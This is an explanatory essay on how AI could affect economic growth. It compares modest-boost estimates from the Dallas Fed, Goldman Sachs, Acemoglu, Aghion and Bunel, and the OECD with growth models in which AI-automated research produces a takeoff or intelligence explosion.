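# Economic growth under AI: a modest boost to the trend, a takeoff, and what early data can show

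## How economic growth is measured and the three shapes it can take

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it. Some expect a modest boost of a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth for about a decade. Others describe a takeoff, in which growth keeps speeding up because its results, such as better technology, drive further growth. They disagree about both the size of the extra growth and its shape, meaning whether it stops, continues at a steady rate, or builds on itself.

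### Three measures of output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that an economy's producers add in a year. A baker who buys flour for $2 and sells the bread for $5 has added $3, and GDP is the sum of all such additions. Statisticians adjust GDP for inflation and divide it by the population to get GDP per capita. This is a rough measure of living standards, and Wynne and Derr use it that way in their Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. US GDP per capita has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870.

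Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per capita equals labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per resident, so a country can raise its GDP per capita by working more.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to see, because nobody observes it directly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, calculates it as a remainder: the part of output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. The agency links the two productivity measures like this:

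labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × improvement in the mix of workers)

The middle term is called capital deepening. The last term reflects workers becoming more skilled or experienced without working longer.

On an imaginary island of 100 people, 50 work 2,000 hours a year each and together produce $5 million of output. GDP per capita is $50,000 and labour productivity is $50 an hour. Capital's share of costs is 30 percent, a conventional figure. The three measures respond differently to three changes.

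| Change on the island | GDP per capita | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more residents take jobs, and machines also increase by 20 percent | +20% | no change | no change |
| The same workers get 10 percent more machines | about +3% | about +3% | no change |
| The same workers, with the same machines, find a better method | +3% | +3% | +3% |

A boom in equipment spending can therefore raise labour productivity even if nobody has learned to do anything better. TFP also reflects more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it includes the effects of economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms, and that its calculation assumes perfectly competitive markets.

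The agency's headline productivity series also cover less of the economy than GDP does, because they leave out government, households and the nonprofits that serve households. Statisticians estimate the output of those sectors largely from what their workers earn, which builds in productivity growth of roughly zero. A percentage point of business-sector productivity growth is therefore not equivalent to a percentage point of GDP growth, though popular discussion often treats them as interchangeable.

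### Compounding, and turning levels into rates

Growth compounds: each year's percentage applies to everything that earlier years added. An economy that starts at size Y₀ and grows at a constant yearly rate g has, after t years, the size

Y = Y₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate when the rate is low. Doubling takes 35 years at 2 percent growth and a little over seven years at 10 percent.

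People are generally bad at judging what such rates imply. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest starting from the other end: first decide how much richer the economy will be by some date, then work out the rate. The conversion is

g = (final size / starting size)^(1/years) − 1

An economy that doubles in size in 15 years grows about 4.7 percent a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years takes about 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace would make the economy a hundred times its original size. At 2 percent a year, an economy grows about 35 percent in 15 years.

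Moll and Imas add that growth is unlikely to jump overnight, and a slow start means that later growth must be faster. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy must grow about 6.1 percent in each of the next ten to double within 15 years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster than today's, and cites an earlier report by Tom Davidson that set the threshold at 30 percent a year for the world economy. At 30 percent, an economy doubles every 2.6 years and is about 51 times larger after 15 years. The term refers only to the speed of growth, so an economy growing at a constant 30 percent would count as explosive even though its growth was not accelerating.

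### Three shapes

Take an economy with an output of 100 that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year, and let some new technology arrive.

**A level effect.** The technology makes the economy permanently larger by some fraction b, after which growth returns to its old rate g:

Y = (1 + b) × Y₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

If b is 10 percent, spread over ten years, growth runs at about 3 percent during that decade and then drops back to 2 percent. From then on, the economy is 10 percent larger than it would have been.

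**A permanently higher growth rate.** The technology adds h to the growth rate for good:

Y = Y₀ × (1 + g + h)ᵗ

If h is one percentage point, growth is 3 percent forever, and the gap between this economy and the old path widens every year.

**A growth rate that itself rises.** Here the growth rate depends on how large the economy already is. The simplest version makes it proportional to output, so that an economy twice as large also grows twice as fast:

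growth rate = k × (Y / Y₀), which gives Y = Y₀ / (1 − kt)

Let k be 2 percent, so that growth starts at exactly the ordinary rate.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 45 | Year 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology (2 percent) | 122 | 181 | 244 | 264 |
| Level effect of 10 percent | 134 | 199 | 268 | 290 |
| Growth of 3 percent forever | 134 | 243 | 378 | 426 |
| Rising growth rate | 125 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

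After ten years, the level effect and the permanently higher growth rate are almost impossible to tell apart. The accelerating economy looks weaker than either because its growth rate has risen only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. It passes the 30 percent threshold in about year 47.

A modest boost that ends after a decade is a level effect, even though forecasters usually quote it as a change in the growth rate. For example, half a percentage point of extra annual growth for ten years leaves an economy about 5 percent larger than it would have been.

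There is some historical support for more than one of these shapes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that output per person in industrialised countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for about two centuries, while the growth rate for the world as a whole has clearly risen over a longer period. In an earlier version of the review, they cite the Industrial Revolution as an example of a permanent increase, with global growth rising from near zero to something over 2 percent. They do not treat either record as a reliable guide to the coming decades, but they conclude that constant growth is not inevitable.

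### Why rising growth can reach infinity at a finite date

In the formula Y = Y₀ / (1 − kt), output (Y) becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k, because the denominator falls to zero. If k is 2 percent, this happens in year 50.

Counting doublings helps explain the result. Under constant growth, every doubling takes equally long, so only a limited number fit before any given date, and output stays finite. In the accelerating economy, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50.

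The philosopher Toby Ord works through the general case. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is concerned with the capability of AI systems, but the algebra applies equally to output. Suppose the amount added per unit of time is

dY/dt = k × Yᵖ

Everything depends on the exponent p:

- If p is below one, growth in percentage terms slows down as the economy gets larger. With p = 0 the economy adds the same absolute amount each year.
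- If p is exactly one, growth is constant in percentage terms and output never becomes infinite.
- If p is above one, the growth rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

That date arrives after 1 / ((p − 1) × the starting growth rate) years. With growth starting at 2 percent, p = 2 gives the 50 years of the example, and p = 1.1 gives 500 years. An exponent above one therefore guarantees that the model reaches infinity at some date, but that date can be well beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today.

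*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes two kinds of accelerating growth. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

A growth rate that doubles every decade, from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32, is an example of Type I. The economy becomes about 276 times larger in 50 years, but output does not become infinite at any date. To tell the cases apart, Ord adds up the time needed for each successive small gain in output as output rises without limit. If the total is finite, output becomes infinite at a finite date. He shows that some equations, such as dY/dt = Y × log(Y), produce growth faster than any constant rate even though the total time is infinite.

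Economists read the infinite value as a sign that the model must break down before that date. Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field believes the modelled quantity will actually become infinite. Some limit that was negligible at first, like crowding in a growing population, eventually slows growth. But he also argues that such a model can be useful within its range. In the example above, output grows twenty-five-fold between year 25 and year 49, so an equation that held only for those years would still describe an enormous change.

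An accelerating curve can fit a long historical record reasonably well and still fail as a forecast, as a well-known example shows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The equation made population roughly inversely proportional to the time remaining before Friday, 13 November 2026, when it would become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not take this prediction literally. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the equation did better than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, but from about 1993 population fell behind the curve as birth rates declined.

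### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity in a model becomes infinite, like year 50 in the example. In discussions of AI, the word more often refers to machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence. Wynne and Derr use it in this looser sense, for a scenario in which the economy and society change rapidly and unpredictably afterward.

Neither has to bring the other with it. Von Foerster's equation had a mathematical singularity and no intelligent machines. In the other direction, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machine intelligence grows without limit but production still needs physical tasks that the machines have not improved, so that the direct effect on output may be modest. (The effect could be much larger if the machines also discovered better ways of doing the physical tasks.)

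Writers who predict a singularity do not always make clear which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the computer scientist Vernor Vinge as expecting a Type II explosion, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045, as expecting only Type I. Consistent with this reading, Ord reports that Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

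### Tasks, automation and substitution

Which shape growth takes under AI depends heavily on how the parts of production fit together. Economists usually study this by treating production as a collection of tasks. In the model that Aghion and colleagues use, people perform each task until it is automated, after which capital can do it.

The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Trammell and Korinek define it as the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases of one good, relative to another, when that good becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other. For left and right shoes the elasticity is zero, because buyers have no reason to buy more left shoes than right ones when left shoes become cheaper.

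The elasticity of substitution between food and other goods is below one, so when food became plentiful, people spent a smaller share of their income on it. The elasticity between factory-made and handmade goods is above one, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods when those became plentiful.

The same elasticity determines how much progress in one task can raise total output. Suppose an insurer's output depends equally on paperwork and site visits, and software lets it do ten times as much paperwork with the same number of visits. With an elasticity of zero, output does not rise. With an elasticity of one half, it rises to 1.8 times its original level, and even unlimited paperwork could never more than double it. Output rises to about 3.2 times its original level with an elasticity of one and about 4.3 times with an elasticity of two, and in both cases more paperwork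 would keep raising it without limit.

Aghion and colleagues describe production with an elasticity below one as having "weak links". The site visits are then a bottleneck task. If they do not improve, they limit what the insurer can produce, however good the software gets.

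## The Dallas Fed's scenarios and the estimates behind a modest boost

On 24 June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the article by Wynne and Derr with a chart of four possible paths for US living standards to 2050. The paths range from a continuation of the past to human extinction, and only one shows AI giving growth a modest boost. A series of economic estimates supports that path, and most of them come from one short formula.

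### Four paths to 2050

Wynne and Derr plot US GDP per capita from 1870 to 2024 and then extend it in four ways.

An orange line continues the trend of about 1.9 percent a year. Wynne and Derr point out that growth has kept to this average through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. People at the time considered those technologies at least as important as AI is considered now. On this view, AI is the latest technology to keep growth going at its usual pace. AI could therefore matter a good deal even if growth follows the orange line, since growth might have been slower without it.

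A green line shows AI raising annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for ten years. Wynne and Derr took this number from the low end of Goldman Sachs economists' range of 0.3 to 3.0 points, with 1.5 in the middle. They present it as more reasonable than the extreme scenarios but do not explain why they chose the bottom of the range.

The other two lines show a singularity in the looser sense, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The red line rises steeply in a benign scenario where machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends. The purple line drops to zero in a scenario where machines become malevolent and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr label both lines hypothetical. Neither comes from a model, although they mention that economists have explored what each scenario would imply.

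### What the boost adds up to

Suppose AI adds b to a trend growth rate of 1.9 percent for ten years, after which growth returns to trend. If people work as many hours as before, GDP per capita ends up larger than it would have been by the factor

((1.019 + b) / 1.019)¹⁰

For a boost of 0.3 points, b is 0.003 and the factor is about 1.03, a level effect of 3 percent.

The table below repeats the calculation for the middle and the top of the Goldman Sachs range. Its dollar figures ignore inflation and start from a GDP per capita of $80,000 in 2024, a round number used for illustration. Trend growth alone would raise that to about $130,500 in 2050.

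| Boost for ten years | Growth during the decade | Level above trend | Extra GDP per head in 2050 | Equivalent in years of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2.1% | 2.0% | $2,600 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 points | 2.2% | 3.0% | $3,900 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 points | 3.4% | 15.7% | $20,500 | 7.8 |
| 3.0 points | 4.9% | 33.7% | $43,900 | 15.4 |

With a boost of 0.3 points, Americans in 2050 would have the living standard they would otherwise reach on trend about a year and a half later. Wynne and Derr put the difference at only a few thousand dollars per person, which they call "not trivial but not earth shattering either". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives a figure of about $2,900 per person, or more than $1 trillion a year for the country.

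The boost's start date makes little difference to these results. If the ten years start in 2035 instead of 2025, GDP per capita in 2050 is the same, because the whole gain still occurs by then.

The table includes a boost of 0.2 points because press accounts disagree with the text of the Dallas Fed article. The article gives a boost of 0.3 points, which would raise growth from 1.9 to 2.2 percent. Moneywise and Thornhill's Financial Times column, *Who's right about AI*, report 2.1 percent for the green line, though Moneywise also gives the boost as 0.3 points in the same sentence. The discrepancy amounts to about 1 percent of GDP per capita.

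### How people received the chart

The chart spread well beyond economics. According to Moneywise, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote a client note around it. Thornhill used it to introduce a dispute between economists, who mostly expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, and technologists, who think automating mental work will do more than automating physical work did. The technologists he quotes include Tamay Besiroglu, whose start-up aims to automate the entire economy. Besiroglu argues that AI turns labour into a type of capital. If so, firms could add digital workers as they now add machines.

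In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey objects to including the extreme lines because nobody derived them from "a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet". He considers the trend line serious and the modest boost, which he reads as 0.2 points, reasonable. But he argues that a central bank gives speculation unearned credibility by drawing it on the same axes as 150 years of data.

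This criticism is fair to the picture, which people can easily share without the text, but less fair to the article as a whole. Wynne and Derr write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and the page carries the usual notice that the views are theirs and not the bank's.

The chart also shows nothing between the green line, a gain of 3 percent, and the red line, a gain without limit. As Moneywise notes, it has only one realistic line for AI, so it omits the rest of the Goldman Sachs range, including a boost of 3.0 points that would make Americans a third richer than the trend. It has no line for a disappointing outcome either. Reid's note added the possibility that AI turns out to be a "damp squib", with negligible productivity gains and a deflating investment bubble.

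O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw this kind of chart with more support in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They plot world GDP per capita to 2050 along five paths, again from modest growth to extinction, and derive each path from a published study. Their steepest lines are still speculative, but a reader can look up and dispute the argument behind each one.

### Where the Goldman Sachs range comes from

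The range of 0.3 to 3.0 points goes back to a report that Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. They first estimated how much work AI could do, using O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and rates their difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could help with 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, such as processing information and scheduling, up to a difficulty of 4. They excluded jobs that people do largely outdoors or with their hands. By this estimate, AI could automate about a quarter of all US work tasks, including 46 percent of those in office administration and 6 percent of those in construction.

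They then sorted workers into groups. In their baseline, AI replaces 7 percent of workers, makes 63 percent more productive, and leaves 30 percent unaffected. The estimate for productivity adds up three effects:

- the savings on the labour of workers whom AI replaces
- the extra output of workers who keep their jobs, which the economists took from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI (productivity in those firms generally grew 2 to 3 points a year faster)
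- the output of replaced workers once they find new jobs, which are slightly less productive than their old ones

In total, labour productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster per year for ten years. Wynne and Derr call this figure the median, but it is the report's baseline scenario. Hatzius and colleagues note that productivity growth rose by a similar amount after the electric motor and the personal computer came into wide use.

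The range of estimates comes from changing one assumption at a time. If adoption takes 30 years instead of ten, the yearly boost falls to 0.5 percentage points. If AI replaces many more workers, it rises to 2.4. The difficulty of the tasks AI can do matters most. The boost is 2.9 points if AI can analyse the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, but only 0.3 if it never gets beyond tasks like skimming a short article for its main point.

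Wynne and Derr's green line uses the 0.3-point figure from this last scenario. Current AI systems can do much more than skim an article, so the original justification for that figure no longer holds. The figure could still be right for other reasons, such as slow adoption or small savings on each task.

Hatzius and colleagues assume that the ten years of gains in these scenarios begin only when about half of all businesses have adopted the technology, a level that electric motors and personal computers each took around 20 years to reach. They considered the timing so uncertain that they left the boost out of the bank's regular economic forecasts.

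Goldman Sachs used smaller numbers when it added AI to those forecasts in October 2023. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034. The euro area gets 0.1 points from 2028 and 0.3 by 2034, as Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports, and China gets 0.2. These are forecasts for particular years, while the 1.5 points describe a decade that begins only after AI is in wide use, so 0.4 and 1.5 are not interchangeable as "Goldman's estimate."

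Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?* projects that US potential growth will average 2.1 percent through 2029 and 2.3 percent in the early 2030s. This central forecast leaves out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, which the paper mentions as a reason growth could be much higher.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

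Most of the other estimates use a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied to AI in a 2024 working paper. In the published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of GDP and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 1 percent fewer resources, or about 1 percent more output with the same resources.

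People will also respond to the lower price, for example by ordering more bookkeeping. The theorem leaves this out because, in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently, a small reshuffling adds almost nothing to the gain. The formula omits the elasticity of substitution for the same reason. This is acceptable for small changes but not for large ones. For the insurer from the previous section, whose output depended equally on paperwork and site visits, 10 percent more paperwork raises output by 4.8 percent with an elasticity of one half and by 4.9 percent with an elasticity of two, both close to the 5 percent the formula gives. With ten times as much paperwork, the same two elasticities gave 1.8 and 4.3 times the original output, so a formula that ignores substitution can't be right for both.

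To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu needed to know how many tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, lay out his calculation as a product of four numbers:

1. **Exposure.** Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up make up about 20 percent of GDP. This comes from a study of large language models by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. **Profitability.** Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks. Svanberg and colleagues obtained this share for computer vision, the analysis of images by software, at the costs of the time.
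3. **Labour savings.** AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of a 40 percent gain in an experiment with professional writing tasks and a 14 percent gain among customer service workers.
4. **Labour share.** Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6 percent, which is why summaries such as the one by MIT Sloan say that AI will profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. The last two multiply to an average cost saving of 14.4 percent. Together:

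0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

In this estimate, total factor productivity (TFP) is 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel use 57 percent for the labour share, which raises the ten-year gain to about 0.7 percent. Commentators round differently, so they quote the same estimate as 0.05 to 0.07 points a year.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. Even Wynne and Derr's "not earth shattering" scenario adds about two to three times as much.

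### How other inputs give ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and replace the inputs. For exposure, they use an estimate of 60 percent from a study of the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks. For profitability, they point out that 23 percent would hold for the next decade only if AI stopped getting cheaper. The cost of computing has been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate around half of the exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years. For labour savings, they include a study of programmers whose task Acemoglu had considered too narrow. They also use the customer service workers' gain after several months of practice (about 25 percent) instead of their gain in the first month, which brings the average to 40 percent.

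Changing one input after another shows what each contributes:

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| Exposure rises from 20 to 60 percent | 2.0% |
| Profitability also rises from 23 to 50 percent | 4.3% |
| Labour savings also rise from 27 to 40 percent | 6.4% |
| Labour share also rises from 53.5 to 57 percent | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel get 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. Their estimate falls to 0.07 points if they use the lowest value in the literature for every input and rises to 1.24 if they use the highest.

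Exposure, the input that affects the result most, is also one of the least certain. The study behind the 60 percent figure measured the share of jobs that are exposed. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar, which would be wrong if the exposed work were concentrated in a few sectors. Both calculations use a profitability figure from image analysis, because nobody had comparable cost data for language models.

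Later estimates cover an even wider range. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for the formula, lists three sets of inputs by Anton Korinek and colleagues that give between 0.12 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. Anthropic has estimated the savings from records of how people use its model Claude, and *AI Economics* (2026) puts the result of this approach at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Usage data show what people actually do with AI, but the people who already use Claude for a task are likely to be those it helps most, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

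### The OECD's estimates and the historical comparison

In the OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief adapt the method to individual industries. They combine the gains on single tasks with estimates of how exposed each industry is to AI and how fast firms will adopt it. They also account for links between industries, since cheaper output from one firm often means cheaper inputs for another. *Miracle or Myth* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

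A follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates the gains under slow, medium and fast adoption. AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which specialise in finance and other knowledge-intensive services. The gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, partly because firms there are likely to adopt AI more slowly. For the United States alone, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year across 65 industries.

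Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that doesn't rely on tasks, by looking at how much faster labour productivity grew during two earlier waves of technology. In Europe, it grew 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and 3.1 percent a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were reorganising around electric motors. In the United States, it grew 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and 2.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2007, as firms adopted digital technology. A similar wave from AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This method attributes the entire increase in each period to one technology, which is generous because many other things happened in both periods.

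| Estimate | Measure | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | about 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | Labour productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
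| Filippucci and colleagues, US industries | TFP | up to 0.9 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Labour productivity | 1.5 (range 0.3–3.0) |

The Dallas Fed article's 0.3-point boost is well above Acemoglu's estimate but below the OECD's slowest scenario for American labour productivity. Wynne and Derr are therefore among the more cautious economists who expect a modest boost.

### Acemoglu's reasons and his critics' replies

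Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. The experiments that measured large savings used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success and a right answer that depends little on context. Much of the remaining work is harder to learn. A doctor who diagnoses an unusual illness, for example, must weigh many circumstances and may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. When Acemoglu assumes smaller savings on such tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53 percent over ten years.

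He also doubts that AI will soon create valuable new kinds of work for people. In the MIT article, he asks where such tasks would come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet". New occupations have been an important source of growth in the past. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others finding that 60 percent of American workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

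Some critics object less to the calculation's inputs than to what it leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already perform, and creating new tasks. His estimate counts only the first two.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a reply to Acemoglu on an economics blog, focuses on science. Acemoglu excludes gains from better research because they may not arrive within ten years. The post argues that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, a paper that stops at year ten is misleading even if every sentence in it is correct. It also questions whether "new science" can be separated from TFP, since better knowledge is much of what TFP is supposed to capture.

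Acemoglu's position is easier to defend as a narrow claim than as a general one. The inputs to his ten-year forecast are a reasonable summary of what researchers had measured by early 2024, but two of them reflect AI's prices and abilities at that time, and AI has since become cheaper and more capable. His argument about hard-to-learn tasks remains the better reason for caution, because those tasks lack a clear measure of success and cheaper computing does not by itself provide one.

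Apart from any limits on what AI can do, Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI developers need. In their account, the digital boom faded after 2005 partly because dominant firms discouraged new competitors from entering, and this time those firms are dominant from the start.

### Why the method cannot produce a takeoff

No resolution of these disputes over inputs could turn a modest boost into a takeoff, because the shares and savings in the formula all have upper limits. Suppose AI could profitably do every task in the economy and cut the labour cost of each to zero. With a labour share of 57 percent, the formula would give a single gain of 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year if spread over ten years. That change is far too large for Hulten's theorem to be accurate, so the figure is not a forecast, but it shows that no choice of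 inputs could bring the result near the 30 percent a year that researchers call explosive growth.

The gain is also a level effect, because costs stop falling once firms have adopted AI for every task where it is profitable. Aghion and Bunel say this about their own estimate, and the earlier waves of technology ended the same way. Productivity growth fell back to 1.4 percent a year in Europe after 1932 and to 1.0 percent in the United States after 2007, although the Depression and the financial crisis presumably contributed.

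More capable AI could start another round of savings. But researchers who use the formula fix AI's abilities in advance, and O'Neill and colleagues note that the low estimates in the literature account only for recent models such as GPT-4. Aghion and Bunel allow for AI becoming cheaper over the decade, but not for it gaining new abilities.

Most importantly, higher TFP does not lead to more research, better AI or further savings in the calculation. Task-based estimates are therefore weak evidence against a takeoff. They show roughly how much AI would add to output if it never sped up the discovery of new technology, but people who expect a takeoff predict that it will.

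Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the omission and say it may make their estimate a lower bound. They compare AI to calculus, which opened up physics, and to better glass polishing, which revealed microbes. If AI helps researchers in a similar way, they expect a permanently higher growth rate on top of the temporary boost, though they do not estimate how much higher. One obstacle they mention is that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

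Wynne and Derr make the same distinction near the end of their article. They think AI could bring at least a lasting rise in the level of productivity, and perhaps faster growth too if it speeds up the discovery of ideas. As early signs, they cite Google's "AI co-scientist", a system for generating research hypotheses, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two Google DeepMind researchers for an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. Neither example shows that research as a whole has sped up. If it did, the effect on growth would depend on how new ideas build on old ones, which is the subject of the growth models that can produce a singularity.

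## Growth models in which AI sets off a takeoff

Most predictions of an AI takeoff come from changing one term in growth theory's equation for the discovery of new technology. With human researchers, the equation leads to steady growth. If AI systems do the research, better technology also means more researchers, and growth may keep speeding up. In other models, very fast growth comes from production, as machines build and operate more machines.

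### The idea production function

The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of technology and E the research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The technology added per year is

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. This is the idea production function, and nearly everything depends on its two exponents:

- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually assume a value of one or less, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts.
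- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above zero, the same team achieves less and less in percentage terms, since it has already made the easy discoveries.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ × E^λ / A^β

This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

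growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, r. If r is 0.3 and research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology growth settles at 1.2 percent a year. If technology grows faster than that for a while, ideas become harder to find faster than the growth in research effort can offset, and growth falls back to 1.2 percent. Doubling the research budget once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

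Growth of this kind needs an ever-larger research workforce. If λ were one and the number of researchers in the example stopped rising, technology growth would halve to 0.6 percent within 25 years and keep falling. Rich countries have so far avoided this by training more scientists. According to figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

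### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and that a company has a fixed stock of chips to run them on. Let A be the efficiency of its software. If new software needs half as much computing power for the same work, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to A:

E = k × A

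Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β), so growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. This is the equation from the discussion of finite-time infinity, with the exponent p equal to 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds one, progress accelerates. If r is below one, progress fades even though AI does all the research and never stops improving itself.

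In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this as an example of a common mistake. Self-improvement sets off an explosion only if each round improves the machines enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

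### What a software explosion would look like

Chan and colleagues, 22 researchers including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, work through an example in their supplementary materials with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They base the starting speed on an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

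| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Months since the start | Efficiency compared with the start | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8× | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32× | 3.9× |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128× | 6.6× |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512× | 11.4× |

After about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, or about as much in five weeks as it does now in a year.

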